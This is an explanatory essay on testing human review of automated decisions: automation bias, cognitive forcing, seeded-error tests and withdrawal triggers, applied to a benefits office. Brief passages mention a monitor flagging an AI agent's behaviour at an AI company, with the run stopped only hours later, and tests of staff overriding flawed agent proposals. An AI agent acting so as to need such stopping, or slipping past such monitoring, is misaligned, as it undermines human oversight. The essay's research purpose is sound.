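Cognitive forcing is a stronger measure than a warning because it makes people stop and think before they can continue. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. Online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and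 an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | 64% | 48% | – |
| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| **Correct over all meals** | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, although people who had never seen a suggestion did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy didn't improve. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct in roughly 67% of cases with forcing and 72% without it. An office that considers wrongful suspensions worse than missed ones might accept more errors when the AI is right in return for fewer when it is wrong.

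The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that writing down an answer works better than a 30-second wait. People found the system more complex when it used forcing. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so reviewers' enjoyment of a procedure is a poor reason for the office to choose it.

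Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

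Forcing may also fail with the people who need it most. Buçinca and colleagues worried that it would mainly benefit people who already enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. A reviewer who dislikes the exercise can fill in a required box without thinking.

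Unlike someone guessing about a plate of food in front of them, the director can't estimate the program's error rate before she opens the file. She could instead write down the highest error rate she would accept, and for which claimants, before she reads the recommendation. Nobody has tested this adaptation of the method.

### When to show a prediction and when to withhold it

Some cases may not need a person at all, and in others the person may do just as well without the AI's opinion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version January 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers had people check whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. An AI without internet access gave a probability *x* that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the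 statements marked 70% were true.

Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the probability *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone wherever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

In the first stage, with 1,501 participants, this held when *x* was below 33% or above 69%. Between those values, people added some accuracy. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

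Whether to show the prediction in the remaining cases depends on the shape of *V*. Suppose half of these cases have a probability of 40% and half 60%. If people see these figures, their accuracy is the average of *V*(40%) and *V*(60%). If they don't, they know only that the average is 50%, and their accuracy is *V*(50%). Showing the figures is better if the curve bends upwards, as it did in this experiment. But if people stop making an effort as soon as the prediction favours one answer, the curve can bend downwards, which makes withholding the figures better. This reasoning assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people are given, which turned out to be nearly but not exactly true.

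Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Person, without the AI's prediction** | 68.9% |
| **Person, with the prediction** | 72.3% |
| **Person, with a prediction simplified to three levels** | 72.5% |
| **AI alone (calculated)** | 73.3% |
| **AI when confident; otherwise a person without the prediction** | 74.7% |
| **AI when confident; otherwise a person with the prediction** | 74.9% |

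Dividing the cases mattered more than showing the prediction. In the divided arrangements, seeing the prediction made no significant difference, because a prediction close to 50% gives people little information. Division also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20 or less.

People gave the AI's predictions too little weight when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. These findings are compatible because people can look up less and still trust their own hunches too much. The reduced effort had only a small effect on accuracy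 here, but Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which the effect was large enough that a less precise AI led to better decisions.

The people who judged tissue samples had the opposite problem and followed the AI too often. They could do the task almost perfectly alone, so the AI could do little except mislead them. The fact-checkers were right 69% of the time alone, and a confident AI was more accurate than they were. Advice to trust the AI less would have helped the people judging tissue samples and hurt the fact-checkers. An office therefore needs to know how well its staff do without the program before telling them how much to trust it.

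The 33% and 69% limits would be far too generous for the benefits office, because they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Take the earlier example, in which a wrongful suspension does $600 of harm and wrongly refusing a sound one costs $100. A 14-minute review costs $7, catches half of the faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound suspensions. If *x* is now the chance that a suspension is correct, letting the program act alone is cheaper only when

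600 × (1 − *x*) < 300 × (1 − *x*) + 5*x* + 7

This requires *x* to be above about 96%. The program produces no probabilities, so the office would have to estimate *x* from past cases for each type of claimant. *x* might be that high for people who have confirmed a new job, but probably not for people who recently lost one.

### Research that confirms the answer

A director who has written down her own view can still read the rest of the file in search of support for the recommendation. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in people checking answers from an AI with more knowledge than they had. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time",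 and always gave their own estimate first.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot that had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant difference overall. Accepting the AI's original answers would have scored 75%.

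Participants gave the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, so they lost more right answers than they gained by catching errors. The 38% slightly overstates how well they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions.

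When the AI was wrong, people who had read the opposing arguments were significantly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. The arguments also made people less sure of the AI's answers in general, which made their stated probabilities less accurate because the AI was usually right.

The second study gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone read GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

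Participants who had the list were no more accurate than those who didn't (73% versus 74%), and in the first of two waves they did significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions were likely to help a layperson. The benefits office should therefore not rely on the vendor or the program's own documentation to decide what its reviewers check.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think participants gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of an answer. This is plausible, but the wrong answers may also have been ones that a web search makes look right. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a large group that researched the question before seeing the AI's answer.

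It had a group of ten who never saw the AI's answers. They also scored 73%, but their individual scores varied widely. Two did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled everyone's score towards the AI's own.

### Second reviewers and critics

A second reviewer is most useful if she notices different things from the first. If the first has a catch rate *C*₁ and the second catches a share *S* of what the first missed, then

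joint catch rate = *C*₁ + (1 − *C*₁) × *S*

If two reviewers each catch half of the faults independently, together they catch 75%. They could catch far fewer if the second has read the first one's approval, or if both began with the same recommendation. The second reviewer should therefore start from the evidence and submit a view before the two talk. If either reviewer can block the grant, false rejections also rise, from 5% for each reviewer alone to nearly 10% for the pair. These figures are hypothetical, and the office would have to measure what share of faults its own staff catch.

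An assigned critic has the job of arguing against the proposal. The closest test of this role is the use of opposing arguments in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, which suggests that a critic helps mainly when the proposal is wrong. But a critic who is only playing a part may be easy to ignore. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people told to disagree. For the benefits office, an adviser who represents claimants would probably be a better critic than a project team member assigned to the role.

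### Time, accountability and the power to refuse

A reviewer with no time can't check anything, but extra time alone may not help. The freelancers had 20 minutes per question and did no better than the AI. In the second wave they could take longer and earned $15 for each correct answer, but few did. Telling reviewers what the time is for, such as opening every source that the recommendation depends on, would be more useful. Otherwise, the director will probably spend the day on the parts of the file she already understands.

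Some experimental evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What the office holds its reviewers accountable for therefore matters. If a manager asks only why an approval is late, the reviewer has a reason to hurry. If she will be blamed for approving a bad program but never for blocking a good one, she may refuse everything.

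Refusing should also take no more work than approving. In the greenhouse gas experiment, workers who had to enter a correction for each rejection accepted more wrong figures. The office could require the same one-page explanation for either decision. Reviewers would then have to write a page for even easy approvals, and they may start to copy old pages.

A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse without harming her career. Experiments with online workers can't test this properly, because those workers have no manager who wants the project to succeed. The Polish advisors whose managers discouraged overrides show what can go wrong. One plausible safeguard is for the reviewer to report to someone outside the project. Another is to leave the program's authority unchanged if she hasn't decided by the deadline, so that a delay doesn't count as approval.

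### A protocol for the benefits office

| Choice | What the office does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | The director and a caseworker from a team that has not used the program review it separately. | Plausible; people kept an AI's mistakes for at least a few minutes in one experiment |
| **What they see first** | They get the evidence and a warning that names the program's weak spots. The recommendation stays in a separate document until each has written a provisional view. | Mixed results for general warnings and for deciding first; specific warnings untested |
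| **What they must do** | They list the assumptions behind the recommendation, then hear a claimants' adviser argue against it. | Questions about assumptions helped with AI writing plans; opposing arguments helped when an AI was wrong |
| **How long they have** | Each gets one working day, with time set aside to open the sources behind the recommendation. | Plausible; time alone did not help |
| **If they refuse** | They fill in the same page as for an approval and report to someone outside the project. The program goes on flagging cases as before. | Extra work for rejections made people accept more errors; the rest is plausible |

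Suppose the director writes, before she opens the recommendation, that she would accept wrongful suspensions in at most 2% of cases among people who have just lost a job. The caseworker, working separately, writes that large employers often report departures late. They then read in the recommendation that the program agreed with caseworkers in 94% of cases, but they find no figure for people who have just lost a job. The director might have found 94% reassuring if she had read it first, but now she can see that it doesn't show whether wrongful suspensions in that group stay within her 2% limit.

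## Making the decision and testing the checkpoint

The director knows that the file has no figure for people who have just lost a job. If her form offers only "approve" and "refuse", she may approve the program despite her doubts, because refusing would waste a year of her colleagues' work. She also needs to be able to grant the authority with conditions or return the file for more evidence.

Airport security has a similar middle option. As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes, the X-ray screener decides only whether a bag might contain a prohibited item. If it might, staff search it by hand and usually test it for traces of explosives, so the screener can act on a suspicion without being sure.

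Returning a file can also become a way to avoid deciding. To prevent this, the director should name the missing fact, who will look for it, the deadline, and the answer that would change her mind. If no answer would change her mind, she can decide now without returning the file.

### Turning open questions into conditions

An unresolved statement can affect the decision in several ways. For the benefits office, the director's notes might look like this.

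| Open question | What it becomes | What the director writes |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the law allow the office to suspend payments automatically?** | Reason to refuse | No grant until the office's lawyers confirm it in writing |
| **How many claimants have irregular earnings?** | Return for evidence | The data manager searches the claims database by Friday |
| **How often is the program wrong about irregular earners?** | Limit | The program may suspend only claimants who have confirmed a new job with a fixed monthly wage |
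| **How often is it wrong about people who have just lost a job?** | Trial | The program records what it would do, and caseworkers decide without seeing its answer |
| **How long does a job loss take to reach the registry?** | Trigger for withdrawal | The program stops if, in one month, three claimants show that they had already left the job on their payroll record |

The legal question is a reason to refuse approval because no condition could make up for the program being unlawful. A smaller Robodebt would have had the same legal problem. Not knowing the number of irregular earners is not in itself a reason to refuse, because one search can settle it. If there are only a few, the office loses little by leaving them out, but if they are the majority, a program that excludes them may not be worth running.

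Because the program can't reliably identify claimants with irregular earnings, the director lists the claimants it may suspend instead of those it may not. Anyone whose situation is unclear stays with a caseworker.

A trial needs a size and a pass mark before it starts. The director has already set her limit at 2% for people who have just lost a job. The calculation for the sample of labels works here too, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simplifies it to about 3/*q* cases without an error for a limit of *q* at 95% confidence. For a 2% limit, the exact number is 149 cases.

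A good program could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 1%, half of what the director accepts, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 149 cases without an error. A larger trial that allowed a few errors would be less likely to reject a good program, but the office may not see enough newly unemployed claimants in a year to run one.

### Withdrawing authority in time

A trigger for withdrawal protects claimants only if somebody acts on it before the harm occurs. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review the flag three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. They propose measuring the time from the system's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from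 the review to the remedy.

In the benefits office, all of this has to happen within the 14 days' notice that claimants get before a payment stops. Objections to the notice letter could arrive in time to serve as a trigger, but complaints about missing rent money would come only after the payment had stopped.

Reviewing the affected cases may take longer than the notice period. At the limit of 40 suspensions a day, about 400 claimants would be under notice at any time. One caseworker who reviews 30 cases a day would need more than 13 working days to recheck them all, and many payments would stop before she reached those cases. The trigger should therefore put every pending suspension on hold as well as send the cases to her.

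### Building a test with seeded errors

All these conditions depend on reviewers noticing the open questions. One approval can't show how often they do, so the office has to test them with files that contain known faults. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies run such tests and report what share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents their staff override. Companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

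The office could recruit five managers who might have to make such a decision and give each eight short files. Each file would contain a recommendation, the dozen statements it depends on and their sources. Four would have a serious fault and four would be sound. At two hours a file, the test would take 80 hours of the managers' time and produce 20 judgements on faulty files and 20 on sound ones.

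The choice of planted faults largely determines the measured catch rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors. One system found 53% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the errors in citations. A test with only numerical errors would have overstated its overall catch rate, which was 41%. Most systems also found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so an office that plants obvious faults will probably overestimate how many faults its reviewers catch.

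A test for the benefits office should include at least a few files with a missing warning, since a missing warning helped Robodebt get Cabinet approval. Omissions can also be hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. People may be better or worse than AI systems at noticing omissions.

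Realistic faults can come from the office's own history. One file might present the 940 agreements from an earlier version of the program as if they came from the current one. Another might mark the analyst's guess about registry delays as sourced, and a third might omit that caseworkers saw the program's answers first. Before the test, two people who know where each fault is should confirm that a careful reader could find it from the file and that it would justify a different decision.

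The sound files, which are used to measure the false rejection rate, should match the faulty ones in length, format and author, and should include a few harmless oddities. Neither the managers nor the person who hands out the files should know which ones are faulty.

Scoring is harder with four possible decisions than with two. It seems reasonable to count a decision as a catch if it would prevent the harm. For example, if a fault affects only irregular earners, a manager who excludes them has caught it. Returning a file for more evidence should count only if the manager asks about the fault. Returning or restricting a sound file without good reason would count as a false rejection. The office should also record the managers' reasons, because a manager might refuse a faulty file over an unrelated detail without noticing the fault.

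### What airports learned from planting weapons

Airports have planted test items for years. Their software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

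Part of that 88% may come from screeners recognising the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

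Similar clues can reveal that a review file was planted. If every faulty file has a new analyst's name on it, or a gap where someone deleted a paragraph, managers may learn to look for those signs instead of thinking about claimants. The office can check for this after the test by asking the managers which files they thought were planted and why.

Test results are also of little use unless someone analyses them. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, examined the agency that screens American air passengers. Some airports had not reported their test results as the agency required, and officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. GAO attributed the missing results from planted images to incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. The agency had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes were unreliable.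 GAO's later report, *Aviation Security*, found that the agency had improved its undercover tests but still needed to address the vulnerabilities they revealed.

The benefits office is much smaller, but its test results could just as easily be filed and ignored. Before the test, the director should decide who will receive the results and what catch rate would make her change the review.

### When half the files are faulty

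In real work most proposals are sound, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people searched for targets that appeared in, for example, 2% or 50% of images. When targets were rare, people found a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and finished faster on images without a target. In signal detection terms, their criterion rose, meaning that they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target.

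A test in which half the files are faulty will therefore probably overstate both the catch rate and the false rejection rate in normal work. Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, which Pistillo and colleagues give as another reason to expect too high a catch rate. The office can't easily lower the share of faulty files when testing grant decisions, because at one in twenty it would need 400 files to get 20 faulty ones.

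The effect can also be useful. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood. People received feedback on some pictures. The rest were the real work, and 20% of those showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the feedback pictures also showed one, people typically missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback pictures to 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Frequent seeded errors might shift caseworkers in the same direction, which would suit an office that worries more about wrongful suspensions than delays.

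More reviewers don't always catch more rare faults. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the pictures showed a cancerous cell. The students missed 51% of these cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more, because each voter was more likely to be wrong than right about them. Letting any one reviewer block the grant of authority avoids this problem but causes more false rejections.

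The fault rate is easier to keep realistic in caseworkers' daily reviews. If a caseworker sees 30 cases a day and 5% are faulty, adding one seeded error a day raises that share to only about 8%. Collecting 80 results then takes 80 working days, but the conditions are close to normal work.

### Testing people fairly and safely

A planted case must never affect a real person, so each one should use an invented claimant whose number the payment system rejects. Nothing then happens if a caseworker approves the suspension. A planted grant file should name a copy of the program that has no connection to the payment database. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of planted items, and the office approves one on purpose before the test begins to check that the block works.

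Staff may also dismiss a real fault as a test. The office should tell caseworkers to treat every case as real, and should reveal that a case was planted only after they have decided it.

The office can tell staff that planted cases will appear and how it will use the results, without saying when the cases will come. This is fairer than hiding the programme, which would make the test more realistic but give anyone who discovered it good reason to feel deceived. The announcement may make staff more careful than usual. If the planted cases continue all year, that extra care becomes part of normal work, but the measured catch rate may no longer hold if the office stops planting them.

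Individual scores are a poor basis for discipline. If a caseworker catches two of five seeded errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 77%. Punishing her would also teach her colleagues to reject anything doubtful. EDPS argues that when an operator misses an alert, the organisation should ask why the system gave her more alerts than she could manage. If most caseworkers miss the same outdated payroll record, the office should change the screen or the workload before it retrains anyone.

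### How many faults get through

A catch rate alone does not tell the office how safe its approvals are, because that also depends on how many proposals were faulty to begin with. With *p*, *C* and *F* as before, the chance that an approved proposal is faulty is

*p*(1 − *C*) / [*p*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

The top line is the number of faulty proposals that reviewers approve, and the bottom line is the number of all the proposals they approve. The 10% rate of faulty proposals used in the table is an assumption for illustration.

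| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Faulty among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | – | – | 10.0% |
| **Weak** | 13.6% | 3% | 9.0% |
| **Yan's participants** | 59.6% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| **Good** | 65% | 5% | 3.9% |

The weak reviewers have the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers and an assumed false rejection rate. Their review lowers the fault rate by only one percentage point, although an approved file looks the same whoever signed it. The third row uses results from Yan's per-action approval group, who let through 94.1% of the actions that the day's tasks required. In that experiment, 39% of the actions were overreach, and at that fault rate about 21% of what the same people approved would be faulty, compared with 4.6% in the third row.

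To use the formula, the office needs an estimate of *p*, which it can get by rechecking a random sample of the program's real proposals. If 5 of 100 are faulty, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. Seeded errors can't provide this estimate, because the office chose how many to plant.

### How certain the test is

Suppose the five managers catch 14 of the 20 faults, or 70%. With so few faults, luck plays a large part. A common way to calculate the range of plausible catch rates is the Wilson interval, where *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

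[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *r* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, so the managers might catch anywhere from about 48% to 85% of such faults. If 10% of proposals are faulty and the false rejection rate is 5%, between 1.7% and 5.7% of approved proposals would be faulty across that range. If the managers caught 70% of 80 faults instead, the interval for the catch rate would shrink to 59% to 79%.

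The false rejection rate is just as uncertain. If the managers reject one of the 20 files that are sound, the observed rate is 5%, but the interval runs from 1% to 24%.

These intervals assume that the 20 judgements are independent, which is not quite true if the same manager makes four of them. If two managers account for all six misses, the result depends heavily on which managers the office recruited, and the true uncertainty is larger. An office with only five possible reviewers can still learn which kinds of fault those reviewers tend to miss.

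### Whether the review is worth its cost

The earlier condition for asking a caseworker about one case, *p* × *C* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *F* × *D*, also applies to reviewing a grant of authority. Here *L* is the harm from putting a faulty program into use, *k* is the cost of the review, and *D* is the cost of wrongly holding back a sound program. Suppose a faulty program would cause 100 wrongful suspensions at $600 each before anyone stopped it, making *L* $60,000. The review costs $1,500 in staff time, and a needless delay costs $20,000. As before, 10% of proposals are faulty.

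The good reviewers prevent $3,900 of harm on average and cost $2,400, including needless delays. The weak ones prevent $816 and cost $2,040. The forms, meetings and signatures are the same in both cases, so the office can find out which kind of review it has only by testing it.

At a false rejection rate of 5%, the review is worthwhile if the managers catch more than 40% of faults. Even the low end of their interval, 48%, is above that. But if they wrongly reject 24% of sound files, which the test can't rule out, they would have to catch 97%. The office should therefore spend as much effort on the sound files as on the faulty ones.

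The calculation also assumes that catching a fault prevents the harm. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. When reviews of AI-flagged cases were combined with ordinary reviews, 27 jurisdictions reached the target if staff corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 24 did if staff corrected 60% of them. Failed corrections still used review time. For the benefits office, *C* should therefore include only the faults that somebody catches and corrects.

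### What everyday records can reveal

Seeding errors takes a lot of work, so an office will be tempted to rely on the records it already has. The approval rate is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't measure the catch rate. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers deferred to the system or reached the same conclusions themselves. A sudden change in the approval rate is more informative. If a caseworker's rate rises from 90% to 99% in a month while the program and the cases stay the same, her supervisor should find out why.

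Review times are mainly useful for spotting people who click through without reading, as the greenhouse gas experiment suggested. Other reviewers may speed up either because the program has improved or because they trust it too much, and it is hard to tell which from review times alone. Lijo tested the second possibility with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

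A log of overrides records what reviewers rejected but not what they missed. It can also reflect pressure more than judgement, as in Poland's employment services. The log is more useful if the office also records faults found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking how serious each defect is and whether people find it during review, between review and use, or in use.

Suppose the caseworkers catch 12 wrongful suspensions, claimants report 4 more during the notice period, and another 4 are discovered after payments have stopped. The caseworkers caught 60% of the known wrongful suspensions. If 20 others were never discovered, perhaps because the claimants gave up, the caseworkers caught only 30% of the total. The office can look for such cases by rechecking a random sample of suspensions that nobody disputed.

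A random sample still finds mistakes only after they have affected someone, and the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get mistakes in their own cases corrected. It recommends checking more of the risky cases and making the sample represent different groups. An office that samples risky cases more heavily must correct for this when it estimates the overall fault rate.

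### Renewing the grant and repeating the test

The director's grant of authority expires after six months, and the program goes back to flagging cases unless she renews it. She should ask for a new file with the results of the trial, the rechecked suspensions and any withdrawals, because the old one was written before the program had acted alone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The file should therefore include how many claimants wrongly lost money and for how long, as well as how many faults reviewers caught.

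If the evidence is good, she can extend the system's authority one category at a time. Under the costs assumed earlier, caseworker review costs more than it saves when fewer than about 4% of suspensions in a category are faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%, the office would need to recheck about 75 suspensions in that category and find no faults.

The seeded-error test needs repeating when something changes that could affect the catch rate, such as a new form of review file, a different team of reviewers, a heavier workload, or a kind of fault that the last test did not include. A serious fault that got through is another good reason to repeat the test, and the office can model the next seeded error on it. If nothing changes, testing once before each renewal seems a sensible minimum, though no study has established how quickly a catch rate goes out of date.

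A change to the program itself also affects the evidence about its faults. If the vendor rewrites the rule for matching claimants to payroll records after 60 clean suspensions, those 60 no longer count towards the 75.
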